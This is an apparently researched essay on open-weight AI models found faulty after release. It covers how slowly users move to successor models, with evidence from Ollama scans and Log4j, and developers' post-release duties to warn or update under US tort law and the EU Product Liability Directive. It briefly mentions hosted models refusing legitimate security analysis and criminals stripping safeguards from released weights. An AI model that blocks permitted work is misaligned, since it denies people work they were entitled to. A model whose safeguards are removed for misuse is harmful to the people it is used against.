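Downloads of language models slow down as newer ones appear. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) tracked cumulative downloads of several DeepSeek models for up to 75 days after release and found that the curves flattened after several weeks. The researchers suggested that newcomers were choosing more advanced models and that most interested users already had the old ones. If most interested users already had the old models, downloads would level off even if nobody had stopped using them.

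Download counts also include the new copies that automated tests fetch every time they run, and they exclude continued offline use. The 6 million monthly downloads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are therefore good evidence of continuing demand, but not of 6 million users.

Scans of exposed servers come closer to measuring what people have installed. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet for machines running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models. They collected data on 362 days between February 2025 and February 2026 and found an average of about 13,000 exposed servers a day. Ollama has no built-in password protection, so they could read each server's list of models.

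The scans found Meta's Llama 3 on 360 of the 362 days. Meta had released it in April 2024 and Llama 3.2 five months later, well before the scans began. Yet over the full period, the standard version of Llama 3 appeared about four-fifths as often as the standard version of Llama 3.2. Ollama's labels may mislead some users, because "llama3:latest" refers to the latest build of Llama 3, not the latest Llama model.

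Like other scans, these scans mostly found servers with careless owners and could not show whether anyone used a listed model. Outsiders can also install models on an exposed server, so the owner may not have chosen them. The typical address appeared on only five days, so Llama 3's persistence doesn't mean that the same people kept it all year. New servers seem to have kept appearing with an old model already installed.

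Xu, Li and colleagues could track individual addresses more closely when they studied the Ollama program itself. For each of five security fixes, they checked what had happened by the end of the study to addresses running a version from before the fix. Depending on the fix, only 0.43% to 2.90% had upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Between 882 and 1,796 new addresses had appeared with versions that lacked the fix. Some owners may have upgraded and changed address, which would make the true upgrade rate higher. But the overall figures looked much better than the upgrade rates. For one fix, the share of servers without it fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mostly because old servers disappeared and new ones ran newer software.

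### Counting movers and counting old copies

The same thing could happen with models. Suppose that 10,000 servers run a faulty model when its developer releases a successor. Over the next year, 2% of them switch to the successor and 50% shut down. Another 15,000 servers start up, and 10% of those use the old model. The number of old copies still running is then

10,000 × (1 − 0.02 − 0.50) + 1,500 = 6,300.

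The successor runs on 13,700 servers, so its share has grown from zero to 68.5%. This looks like a success, but only 200 of the original 10,000 servers switched, and the number of old copies has dropped by just 37%. Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results:

| Assumption | Old copies after a year | Old model's share |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 6,300 | 31.5% |
| Ten times as many new servers | 19,800 | 12.8% |
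| 20% of existing servers switch | 4,500 | 22.5% |
| Every new server uses the successor | 4,800 | 24.0% |

In the second row, the old model's share falls to about 13% while the number of copies nearly doubles. A developer that reported only the share could claim progress even though the total amount of insecure code increased.

The last two rows compare ways to reduce the number of old copies. Making existing users ten times as likely to switch removes 1,800, and getting every newcomer to choose the successor removes 1,500. The numbers are invented, but steering newcomers is probably much easier, because they have no investment in the old model and many of them have to visit a download page. The developer would also need to consider how heavily people use each copy, since one company's server may write more code than a thousand laptops.

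### Reasons to keep an old model

Many users have sensible reasons to stay with older models, such as limited hardware. The most common model in the Ollama scans was SmolLM2 135M, a 271 MB file that runs on almost anything. A successor that needs an expensive graphics card can't replace such a model, however safe it is.

Switching to a newer model takes more work for users who have fine-tuned their current one. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, measured the work involved in a similar move for hosted models, using changes to open-source applications after OpenAI, Anthropic or Google retired a model. Applications that only sent prompts typically needed six added lines of code. Those that used fine-tuned models needed 693, though the sample included only 62 of them.

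Scientists may need the old version because it does not change. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that a company can update or withdraw a hosted model partway through a line of research, while a known version of an open-weight model lets researchers repeat an experiment. A researcher who studies the faulty coding model is also unlikely to put its code into a product.

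Other users prefer a model that refuses less. They include criminals, but also people like the security team that turned to GLM-5.2 after hosted models blocked its analysis of an attack. A new release with cruder refusals could push such people back to the old version.

Inertia also keeps users on older models. Kim estimates that 82% of the changes away from retired hosted models came after the official shutdown date, with a median delay of 39 days. Some of these changes only removed unused code, so not all of the applications had broken. But if so many developers wait until a hosted model stops working, users of an open-weight model, which keeps working, may well wait longer.

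### Four years of Log4j

Software users have also been slow to move to safer versions, even when the fix was free and the danger well known. Log4j is a component that Java programs use to record events. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a severe flaw in it, known as Log4Shell, and the maintainers released a fixed version within days. SC Media reported that the security company Sonatype found 40% of Log4j downloads in 2022 were still of vulnerable versions, falling to 13% by 2024.

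The decline then seems to have stopped. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) again put the figure at about 13%, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads that year. Many programmers never choose Log4j themselves but get an old version inside another component, much as a company may get a faulty model inside somebody else's derivative.

Flawed versions seem less common in running programs than in downloads. Two years after the disclosure, the security company Veracode examined 38,278 applications that used Log4j, and ITPro's *Log4j* reported that 2.8% had versions with the original flaw. The organisations in that sample were probably more careful than most, but the difference is another reason not to treat download shares as shares of use.

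Sonatype's figures for other components suggest that few users move to a new version when switching is hard. Version 2.6 of Commons Lang, a collection of Java tools, has a flaw that can crash a program. Moving to the fixed version 3 requires substantial changes to the user's code, and in the months after the fix came out in July 2025, 99.88% of downloads were still vulnerable. Even an easy upgrade may not be enough. About 58% of 2025 downloads of JDOM2, another Java component, were of a flawed version, although the fix had been available as a minor update since 2021. Log4Shell had far more publicity than either flaw, which probably helps explain its better result.

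This is a reason to publish a corrected version of the faulty coding model as well as any new model. Users unwilling to rewrite prompts and repeat fine-tuning for a new model might still accept a corrected version that behaves almost identically apart from the fix.

### Ways to steer users

The simplest way to point users to a newer model is to link to it from the old model's page. On Hugging Face, a developer can add this link by entering the replacement's name in the "new_version" field of the old model's card. The link helps newcomers who are comparing models, but it has no effect on programs that download the old model by name, because nobody sees the page.

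A deprecation label can give a reason, such as "this version often writes insecure login code". A label that only calls the model "old" will probably persuade few people, since many already know that. Publishers of derivatives need to add their own labels. PrunaAI, which publishes compressed models, added a deprecation notice to the card of one of its versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, according to the file history in Protect AI's *PrunaAI / runwayml-stable-diffusion-v1-5-turbo-tiny-green-smashed*.

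The makers of software that runs models can change which version it offers. *stable-diffusion-v1.5*, a documentation page for one such program, Xinference, still listed the deleted Runway address as the model's source. A developer could ask these makers to offer the successor by default and the old version on request, which would reach many newcomers who never see a model card.

Companies that host models have the strongest tool for moving users to a newer version, because they can switch the old one off. Kim's data suggest that they should give plenty of notice. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring models, and an estimated 89% of changes away from them happened after the shutdown. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down its Assistants API, a service for building applications, and only about 13% of changes happened after the shutdown. The comparison is imperfect,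 because moving off the API required rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead.

A deadline also has to be firm. Google postponed the retirement of Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Kim found that developers moved away from it at a nearly constant rate, with no rush around the original date or the new one. An open-weight developer's deprecation notice is weaker still, because no shutdown follows it. If the developer ended its own hosted service, that service's customers would have to move, but other hosts could keep offering the model, as Replicate did with version 1.5. Some customers might also respond by downloading the old weights.

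Under the early OpenRAIL licences, which let people share and modify a model but prohibit certain harmful uses, users were supposed to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version. Runway's page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 listed one of these licences. Stability AI used a revised licence, OpenRAIL++, for version 2.1, which appears to omit this term.

Even where the clause applied, its requirements were unclear. Version 2.0 came from a different company, so a user could argue that it was not the latest version of Runway's model. Under a strict reading, scientists would have had to abandon the version they needed to repeat an experiment. The licensor would also have had trouble enforcing the clause against users it could not identify. It might be better for a licensor to ask users to install security fixes for the version they already have, with an exception for research.

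### Who is likely to switch

Successors work best for people who have not yet chosen a model. They also work for customers of hosting companies, if the host switches models, and for honest users who can switch by changing little more than the model name in their applications. In the flaw case, these groups could account for much of the model's use, so a good successor might prevent a lot of insecure code. The developer can improve the successor's chances by matching the old model's size and price and minimizing unnecessary refusals.

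Firms that have heavily fine-tuned an older model will switch more slowly and may need help, such as test prompts or a corrected version of the original. Researchers reproducing earlier results should keep the old version and label their results clearly, so it makes little sense to count them as failures to switch.

Criminals can keep the old model, and if the successor is more capable, they may download it too and try to remove its safeguards. The developer would then have released a second set of weights that it cannot recall, so it should test how easily people can remove the successor's safeguards before treating the new release as a remedy for misuse.

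## Does American tort law require a warning after release?

People who keep an old model may need to hear what is wrong with it. In the United States, whether the developer has a legal duty to tell them depends mostly on tort law, the rules under which injured people can sue those who harmed them. Judges develop most of these rules case by case, and each state has its own version. No American court has yet decided whether a developer must warn people about a danger it discovers after releasing model weights. But courts have decided many disputes about cars and machines, and those decisions give some idea of how they might rule on model weights.

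### A warning that stopped at the dealers

The Supreme Court of Michigan's *Comstock v. General Motors Corp* (1959) is an early and influential ruling on the post-sale duty to warn. Within weeks of the launch of General Motors' 1953 Buick, dealers began to see its power brakes fail suddenly, mainly because a faulty seal let the fluid escape. The company redesigned the part, supplied dealers with thousands of free repair kits and told them to fix any affected car that came into the shop, but it did not tell the owners about the defect. An assistant service manager at one dealership testified that Buick had not allowed him to write to the owners.

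In January 1954 an owner brought that dealership a Buick whose brakes had failed. The same manager forgot about the brakes, drove the car across the garage and hit a mechanic, Robert Comstock, who lost a leg. The trial judge dismissed the claim against General Motors because of the manager's carelessness. The Supreme Court of Michigan disagreed, because anyone could foresee that someone might mishandle a car without working brakes. The court said General Motors had a duty to "take all reasonable means to convey effective warning" to the buyers once it knew of the defect, even if it had made the brakes carefully.

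Buick's general service manager testified that the company didn't know who all the owners were or where they lived. AI developers could say the same about their users. The excuse failed in *Comstock*, but Buick could have asked its dealers to contact the buyers. The publishers of popular derivatives are a bit like those dealers, except that they often don't know their users either. The judges also had a fairly narrow situation in mind, in which a maker learns soon after launch of a hidden defect that endangers life. It is less clear that *Comstock* would help someone harmed by a model that became dangerous years later, when other people found new uses for it.

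### The four conditions in section 10

Most courts that consider the duty today look at the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published in 1998. It binds nobody until a state's courts adopt it. Under section 10, a business that sells or otherwise distributes a product is liable for harm to people or property caused by its failure to warn after the sale, if a reasonable seller would have given a warning. A reasonable seller would do so when four conditions hold:

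- The seller knows of a substantial risk that the product will harm people or property, or reasonably ought to know of it.
- The seller can identify the people who might receive a warning, and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
- A warning can effectively reach these people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving the warning.

The duty can apply even if the product was not defective when it was sold. The drafters worried that this could make the duty almost unlimited. According to Law Journal Newsletters (2003), James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, law professors who helped write the Restatement, called post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty". The official commentary therefore tells judges to check for evidence of all four conditions before they let a jury consider the claim.

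In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire allowed a claim that Textron, a golf car manufacturer, should have warned of a danger after sale to go to trial, without deciding whether Textron was liable. Roderick Jenks was seriously hurt in 2006 when he fell off the back of a Textron golf car at a racetrack. Textron had put a warning against riding there on the dashboard, where a person on the back would not see it. Three years earlier, a lawyer for the family of a man who had died in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars. A Textron lawyer asked for more details but apparently did not pass the letter on. There was also evidence that Textron knew which dealer owned the car, because the dealer used to ask Textron for replacement stickers.

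If a researcher sends an AI developer a credible report of a dangerous fault, a court could find that the developer should have known about it, even if nobody on the safety team read the report.

Not every state accepts the duty. The judge in *Jenks* had to predict what New Hampshire's highest court would do, and cited decisions recognising the duty under the laws of Iowa, Massachusetts, New York, Utah and other states. In Iowa, the judge must explain the factors in section 10 to jurors rather than just tell them to decide whether the maker acted reasonably, according to LexPlug's *Lovick v. Wil-Rich*. Riker Danzig's *After The Sale* explains that a New Jersey statute covers dangers a maker discovers, or should discover, after the product leaves its control. But Illinois courts have generally refused to require warnings about dangers the maker discovered only after the sale, and Texas courts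 have generally required them only from makers that had voluntarily taken on the task. A developer whose model people download in every state can't rely on the more lenient rules.

Courts are much less willing to require a recall. Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller can be liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall, or if the seller has voluntarily begun one. Even then, the seller is liable only if it acted unreasonably in carrying out the recall. Michigan's highest court similarly refused in 1995 to extend *Comstock* to a duty to repair or recall. Someone harmed by an old copy of a model would therefore be unlikely to win a claim based only on the developer's failure to retrieve it. However, a developer that announces a "recall" when it means only to withdraw its own download could take on a duty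 it would not otherwise have.

### The meat grinder without its guard

In 1993, a meat grinder caught the hand of Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old recent immigrant who had worked in a New York supermarket for a week. He lost the hand and part of his forearm. The manufacturer, Hobart, had sold the grinder with a permanently attached guard, but the supermarket had removed it (Bowbeer and Killoran, 1999, *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*). In 1962, soon after making this grinder, Hobart began putting warnings on new machines against removing the guard. It also learned that some buyers were forcing the guards off, but it did not warn the owners of older machines.

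New York already had a rule that a manufacturer is not responsible when somebody else substantially alters its product and destroys a key safety feature, even if the manufacturer could have foreseen it (*Smith v Minster Machine Co*, New York Appellate Division, 1996). In 1998 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, decided that this rule protects a manufacturer against claims about the product's design, but not necessarily against claims that it failed to warn. The court's main reason, which it repeated in *Matter of New York City Asbestos Litig* (2016), is that the manufacturer is in the best position to learn about dangers, modifications and misuse after the sale.

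The jury had put 5% of the responsibility on Hobart and 95% on the supermarket, and after a partial retrial Liriano himself was assigned a third. In 1999 a federal appeals court upheld Hobart's liability, reasoning that even if the danger of a meat grinder is obvious, a new worker may not know that it is supposed to have a guard. Bowbeer and Killoran, one of whom worked for the manufacturer 3M, strongly criticise the decision. They point out that Liriano couldn't read English and that an earlier warning label had already gone missing from the machine. These are good reasons to doubt that a label would have prevented his accident, but they don't show that labels wouldn't help other workers.

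*Liriano* fits some models without safeguards quite well. Suppose a company fine-tunes an open model on harmless customer-service conversations and unintentionally weakens its refusals. The company's customers then use the model without knowing that a safeguard is missing, much as Liriano used the grinder. If the developer knows this often happens, it could warn companies to retest the model after fine-tuning. *Liriano* would help an injured customer argue that the developer had a duty to give that warning, even though someone else had changed the model.

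The duty to warn fits much less well when a criminal removes the safeguards on purpose, because the criminal already knows they are gone. Mondaq's *New Strategies For Winning Dismissal Of A Failure To Warn Claim* reports that many later claims based on *Liriano* failed because the user was experienced or knowledgeable. The criminal's victims may know nothing about the model, and New York's duty does protect bystanders. But the usual way to protect bystanders is to warn the person using the product, as General Motors could have protected Comstock by warning the Buick's owner, and warning a criminal would protect nobody.

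Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests a broader duty based on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*. In that 2019 case, manufacturers had supplied ship equipment that contained no asbestos but needed asbestos parts, which the navy added later. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the manufacturers could have a duty to warn about those parts. Sharkey argues that the maker of an image generator might similarly have to warn or build safeguards when it learns that people are fine-tuning the model on child sexual abuse material.

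The comparison has a weakness, because the ships' equipment required the dangerous parts, while an image generator does not need abuse images to work. New York law makes the same distinction. In the 2016 asbestos case, the state's highest court required a valve maker to warn about asbestos seals that its valves needed in practice. The court distinguished an earlier case in which Goodyear had no duty to warn that its tyres could be fitted to another company's explosive wheel rims. *Liriano* is therefore probably the better precedent for fine-tuning, since it concerned a change to the product itself.

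### Are weights a product?

Section 10 covers only products, and courts have traditionally treated much software as a service. According to *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan), it is unsettled whether AI models are products. The main ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued over her son's death after he used the company's chatbots. A federal judge in Florida let the product claims go ahead. *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* (McWaters and Stubblefield, 2026) explains that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it.

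Other courts have split over whether similar services are products. A Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app is a product. A California state judge decided that social media platforms are not, but let the plaintiffs sue for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. In February 2026 the California courts grouped several lawsuits against OpenAI under the title "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". The title doesn't settle whether ChatGPT is a product, and ChatGPT is a hosted service, unlike released model weights.

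Weights may be easier to classify as a product than a hosted chatbot is. The developer finishes the file, hands it over and has no further part in running it, which is closer to selling a machine than to performing a service. The usual objection is that a product must be tangible, and a list of numbers is closer to information. Sharkey wants courts to drop the emphasis on tangibility and consider how widely a technology could cause harm. A court might instead treat the weights as one component of a finished application. That would not necessarily help the developer because, as Sharkey notes, suppliers can be liable for defective components.

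### Does it matter that the download was free?

The Restatement's product rules apply to anyone in the business of selling or distributing products. A company can be in that business without charging for every item, for example when it gives away samples to attract customers. Ramakrishnan thinks that an open release with a commercial purpose, such as increasing demand for the developer's other services, might count as commercial distribution. A release without a commercial purpose almost certainly would not. A cloud company that gives away a model to bring in customers would therefore be more exposed to liability under section 10 than a university that publishes one for research.

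Courts could extend the product rules to every free release, but Ramakrishnan warns that the rules could then cover hobbyists too. Product law can hold everyone in the chain of distribution liable, so a hobbyist who put a free model into a free app might have to pay for harm caused by a defect that only the original developer could have found.

Negligence law does not require a sale. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that releases a model without testing it properly. A teenager then downloads the model, and it encourages self-harm. Even if the developer had no commercial motive, it would owe the ordinary duty to take reasonable care, unless a court made an exception on policy grounds.

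Open-source programmers have rarely faced such claims. Choi (2025), in *Tainted Source Code*, attributes this to strong beliefs within open-source communities, licence terms, and the difficulty of suing contributors who are scattered, unpaid and often anonymous. Choi compares donated code with donated food and blood. Under the common law, or judge-made law, a donor's charitable motive does not affect liability for a tainted donation. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection.

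*Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) applies the argument to models. Choi writes that the belief in immunity for open-source developers relies on an old theory of immunity for charities, which the law has since discredited. Choi argues that a free release may do a lot of good, but the developer should still take due care. *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* (Atkinson, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion and proposes a narrow exemption for genuine non-commercial research.

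Choi seems right that generosity alone should not remove the duty. The strongest objection is that the threat of lawsuits could discourage small groups from publishing useful models, but courts can consider a developer's resources when deciding what reasonable care involves. Posting a notice about a known fault takes little effort, even for a volunteer, while testing every major derivative takes far more. Developers also can't rely entirely on the disclaimers in their licences, because a bystander who never downloaded the model has not agreed to them.

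### The mushroom guide and the aeronautical chart

A developer might also argue that weights are published information. The leading case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher, which had neither written nor edited it. A federal appeals court rejected their claims, holding that the ideas and expression in a book are not products, and that a publisher has no duty to check a book's accuracy or to warn readers that it has not done so.

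The judges distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. A chart is a technical tool that a pilot relies on directly, like a compass, whereas the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a compass. They mentioned that software that fails to do what it was designed for might also be a product.

In the flaw case, the coding model looks more like the chart, because a programmer uses it to produce something that has to work, and the complaint is that it works badly. The misuse case is harder, especially if the model helped by giving written instructions. A court might see those as ideas, which would bring the case closer to *Winter* and to the chatbot messages that the judge in *Garcia* kept out of the product claims. The developer could also invoke the First Amendment, although the recent gun-file decision left purely functional code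 unprotected.

*Winter* is also of limited use on warnings after release, because the publisher had not made the book and was not accused of hiding errors it knew about. An AI developer trained the model itself, and in both running cases it has already learned of the danger. A court could accept that the developer had no duty to check every possible answer in advance and still require it to warn about a serious fault it had confirmed.

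### A duty that comes from creating the risk

Ordinary negligence law offers a possible basis for a duty to warn that does not depend on whether weights are a product. Section 39 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* applies to people whose earlier conduct has created a continuing risk of physical harm of a kind typical of that conduct. They must take reasonable care to prevent or minimise the harm, even if they did nothing wrong at first. For example, a driver who blamelessly knocks a pole into the road must take reasonable care to keep other cars from hitting it.

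An open release could fit this description. The developer may have tested the model carefully and had good reasons to publish it, but the copies remain in use and the risk continues. Section 39 could also require more than a warning. If the developer can easily publish a corrected version of the faulty coding model, or privately tell a software company about an attack, a court might treat doing so as part of reasonable care.

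The argument could fail if a court decides that section 10 already covers makers' duties after a sale and that plaintiffs shouldn't avoid its four conditions by citing section 39. It could also fail if the court decides that the developer no longer has enough control. In *Garcia*, the judge found a duty partly because the company could control the risk from its chatbot. A developer of open weights can't control the copies, although it can control whether it publishes what it knows.

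Ramakrishnan notes that negligence law can hold someone responsible for enabling a crime, but that courts sometimes make exceptions. Courts are less likely to make an exception when the harm is severe and highly foreseeable. In 2008, for instance, Florida's highest court ruled that those who possess anthrax have a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. That case concerned security before a theft, so it supports a duty to be careful before release more directly than a duty to act afterwards.

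### The flaw case and the misuse case

If weights count as a product and the release counts as commercial, section 10 would apply to the two running cases roughly as follows.

| Condition | Flaw case | Misuse case |
|---|---|---|
| The developer knows, or should know, of a substantial risk | Met if the insecure code endangers people or property | Probably met, given good evidence of serious help to criminals |
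| It can identify people who are probably unaware of the risk | Largely met for hosts, publishers of derivatives and registered users | Not met for criminals, but met for some likely victims |
| A warning can reach them, and they can act on it | Met for users who can check their code or install a fix | Met for makers of software under attack, but doubtful for the public |
| The risk justifies the burden | Probably met, since a notice is cheap | Depends on how much the warning would also help criminals |

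In the flaw case, the developer's best argument may be that the victims suffered only a financial loss, which American tort law usually doesn't compensate unless a person or their property has also been harmed. That argument could work if criminals use the insecure code to steal money or customer records, but not if the code makes a hospital's software fail and a patient is hurt. Ramakrishnan wants courts to allow more claims for economic and emotional injury, but mainly where a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong, and carelessly written code probably wouldn't qualify.

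The developer's inability to identify every user is a weaker defence. Under the Restatement's commentary, a seller may have to use public media when it can't contact people directly. It would therefore be sensible for the developer to post a notice on the model's page, publish a security advisory, and message hosts and the publishers of large derivatives. If the faulty code could cause physical harm, a court in a state that follows section 10 would have good grounds to require similar steps.

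For the misuse case, the answer depends on whom the developer could usefully warn. Suppose the model can exploit a particular flaw in the software that runs a water plant. The developer can identify the software's maker, which may not know of the flaw and could fix it. The wording of section 10 does not limit warnings to a product's users, so the plant's customers could argue that the developer should have warned the maker. Accepting that argument would considerably extend the existing cases, which mostly concern warnings to owners and users. Section 10 would probably require very little if the model instead helps criminals write convincing fraudulent messages to millions of people, because there is no obvious group to warn and most victims would lose only money.

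### Proving that a warning would have helped

An injured person also has to show that the missing warning caused the harm. Many courts make this easier by applying a "heeding presumption". They assume the user would have followed an adequate warning unless the maker gives evidence to the contrary. In one of the New York asbestos trials, the judge told the jury to start from that assumption about a navy technician who had regularly worked with asbestos seals. There was evidence that he read safety warnings and passed them on to his staff.

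The presumption that users would have followed a warning would help in the flaw case, since most users want secure code and it may be reasonable to assume that a software company would have fixed a flaw it heard about. But the presumption might not hold for a company that had ignored the developer's earlier notices, or for one that used a derivative and would never have seen the warning. It makes no sense in the misuse case, where it would mean assuming that a criminal would have obeyed the warning.

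The victim must first show which model was involved. Ramakrishnan notes that this is harder after an open release, because a hosted service can keep records of how people use it. Fear of lawsuits could therefore encourage a developer to choose open release, the riskier option. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a court can also hold a developer liable for carelessly releasing the weights.

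Fear of lawsuits can also discourage developers from looking for problems. A developer that studies misuse of its model and writes down what it finds may create evidence for a future plaintiff. Section 10 reduces the advantage of ignorance by covering risks that a seller should have known about, but a plaintiff may struggle to prove what an investigation that never happened would have found. Partly for this reason, Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits are not enough and that government bodies or independent experts should make sure developers investigate their models' risks.

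## Does European product liability law require monitoring and updates?

In the European Union, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, explicitly extends this rule to software that reaches the EU market from December 9, 2026. The directive does not require makers to monitor their products or publish updates, but makers that do neither may find it harder to avoid paying for damage. German courts have gone further and require makers to monitor their products after sale.

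### What the new rules cover

The directive opens with recitals, numbered explanations that help courts interpret the binding articles. According to the recitals in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the final text before signature, software includes AI systems and is a product whether people run it on their own device or reach it online. The recitals exclude information and "the mere source code of software". A developer might therefore argue, as in an American court, that weights are only information. That argument will probably fail because the recitals mention that software can cause damage when it runs, and people download weights to run them.

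Only people, not companies, can claim. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of private data. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy do not count on their own. In the flaw case, a family might have a claim if a hacker exploited the insecure code to delete the only copies of its photos, but probably not if the hacker merely read its messages. The family would most obviously sue the company whose app contained the code. To win against the developer of the coding model, it would also have to show that the model itself was defective and caused the loss.

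Models that reached the EU market before December 9, 2026, including gpt-oss-120b, stay under the previous directive (1985). If a developer substantially modifies one of these models and publishes the result in 2027, the new rules will cover the modified version but not the old copies.

EU countries also have to write the directive into national law, and until a country does so, an injured person generally can't use it directly against a company. Less than four months before the December 9 deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, and twelve that were further behind. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, in time for the deadline (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Other countries will be late. A Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would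 take effect on January 1, 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026), and as of December 4, Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

### Who controls a downloaded model?

A maker can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect is due to a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe, provided that this was within the "manufacturer's control".

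The directive treats a product as within its maker's control if the maker modifies it or supplies a component for it, such as an update, or authorises or consents to somebody else doing so. The definition also covers a maker that can supply updates, itself or through somebody else. Under recital 19, this ability is enough to keep a product within the maker's control.

Suppose an open model is as safe at release as people could expect, and a company builds it into a home assistant. A year later, criminals invent an attack that lets them take over the model and unlock doors. The developer could train the model to resist the attack, but it publishes nothing. The developer can offer corrected weights but can't install them, so whether it has control depends on how a court reads the definition of control.

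On a broad reading, a developer that can publish corrected weights has control and could be liable for failing to do so. On a narrow reading, control requires continuing power over the copies people already have, which the developer gave up when it released the weights. Recital 50 gives the narrow reading some support, since it says a product normally leaves its maker's control when it enters the market. Recital 51 also rules out liability for missing updates where their "supply or installation" is beyond the maker's control.

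The broad reading fits the text better. The definition requires the ability to supply an update, not to install one. Recital 51 gives the example of an owner who doesn't install an update that the maker has supplied. That example would be unnecessary if a maker had no control over any product that its owner must update by hand. So the developer in the home assistant case would risk liability for a missing update if it published none, but not if it published a good one that the company ignored. No court has yet had the chance to apply the definition to weights.

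The broad reading, though, might awkwardly leave a developer that keeps its training data in control until claims expire, usually ten years after the product reached the market, because it can nearly always produce another version. A court could limit this by examining what the developer could actually do. A startup that had lost its staff and deleted its data would have a good argument that it could no longer supply anything. A court would also have to decide whether new weights are an update or a different product. A retrained version of the same model looks like an update, but a successor three times the size probably doesn't.

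Under the directive, a court can't find a product defective solely because a better version or an update exists, so a developer doesn't admit a defect merely by publishing a fix.

### Faults that were there from the start

The flaw case differs from the home assistant case because the coding model already wrote insecure code on the day of its release. The developer can't argue that the defect arose later, so control over updates matters less. Publishing a fix doesn't remove the developer's liability for the old version. The fix should reduce injuries and therefore claims, and a court can reduce the compensation of an injured person who carelessly failed to install it. But if a software company ignored the fix and one of its customers was hurt, neither the company's carelessness nor a hacker's part in causing the damage would reduce what the developer owed the customer.

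A warning would not be a complete defence, because under Recital 31 information supplied with a product cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer could therefore satisfy an American duty to warn and still have to pay compensation in Europe.

A developer's best defence might be that nobody could have discovered the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the developer knew. The recitals apply this test to the whole period of the maker's control. On the broad reading of control, the developer could therefore lose the defence if researchers worked out how to detect the fault six months after release, even if it never read their work. This is the closest the directive comes to requiring monitoring. The article is less clear, because it refers to the time of release "or" the period of control, and a developer could argue that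 the release date is enough. Some countries don't allow the defence at all, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it.

Once an injured person has presented enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can also order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include test results. If the developer fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the developer can try to rebut that presumption.

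A victim would find the misuse case much harder to win. A court deciding whether a product is defective considers its reasonably foreseeable use, which the recitals at one point describe as including lawful and readily predictable behaviour. A criminal who removes safeguards to commit fraud is behaving predictably but unlawfully. A victim could argue that the model was unsafe because its safeguards were so easy to remove, but an update would not have helped, since the criminal would not have installed it.

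### Who answers for a derivative?

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it commercially counts as the maker of the modified product. Courts first look to product safety law to decide whether a modification is substantial. If that law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

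A company that turned a general chatbot into a medical adviser might meet both conditions. But if the chatbot's developer had listed medical fine-tuning in its risk assessment, it would have foreseen the change, so the company might not be treated as the maker on this ground. The company would usually be treated as the maker anyway if it sold the adviser under its own name.

The fine-tuner can avoid liability by proving that the damage relates to a part of the product it did not modify. This test is easier to apply to a car with new seats and old brakes than to a fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning can change nearly every weight slightly. A firm that had trained the faulty coding model to write comments in Dutch could still run the same programming tasks on both versions and show that the original produced insecure code just as often.

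Open licences create a further problem because the definition of control includes modifications that the maker "authorises or consents to", and many licences let anybody modify the weights. Read literally, this could put every permitted derivative within the developer's control and make the developer liable for defects that others introduced. Recital 18 offers some protection, because a maker does not consent to the integration of a component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But that passage concerns components, and an open licence expressly permits modification.

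A court would probably resist the literal reading, because the rule about outside modifiers would then rarely apply to open models. A court could more easily find consent when a developer approves a particular partner's fine-tune and promotes it as part of its own product.

### Free weights inside a commercial product

The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under the directive, free and open-source software has openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass it on. Many open-weight releases may not fit this description, because their developers keep the training code and data private or prohibit some uses.

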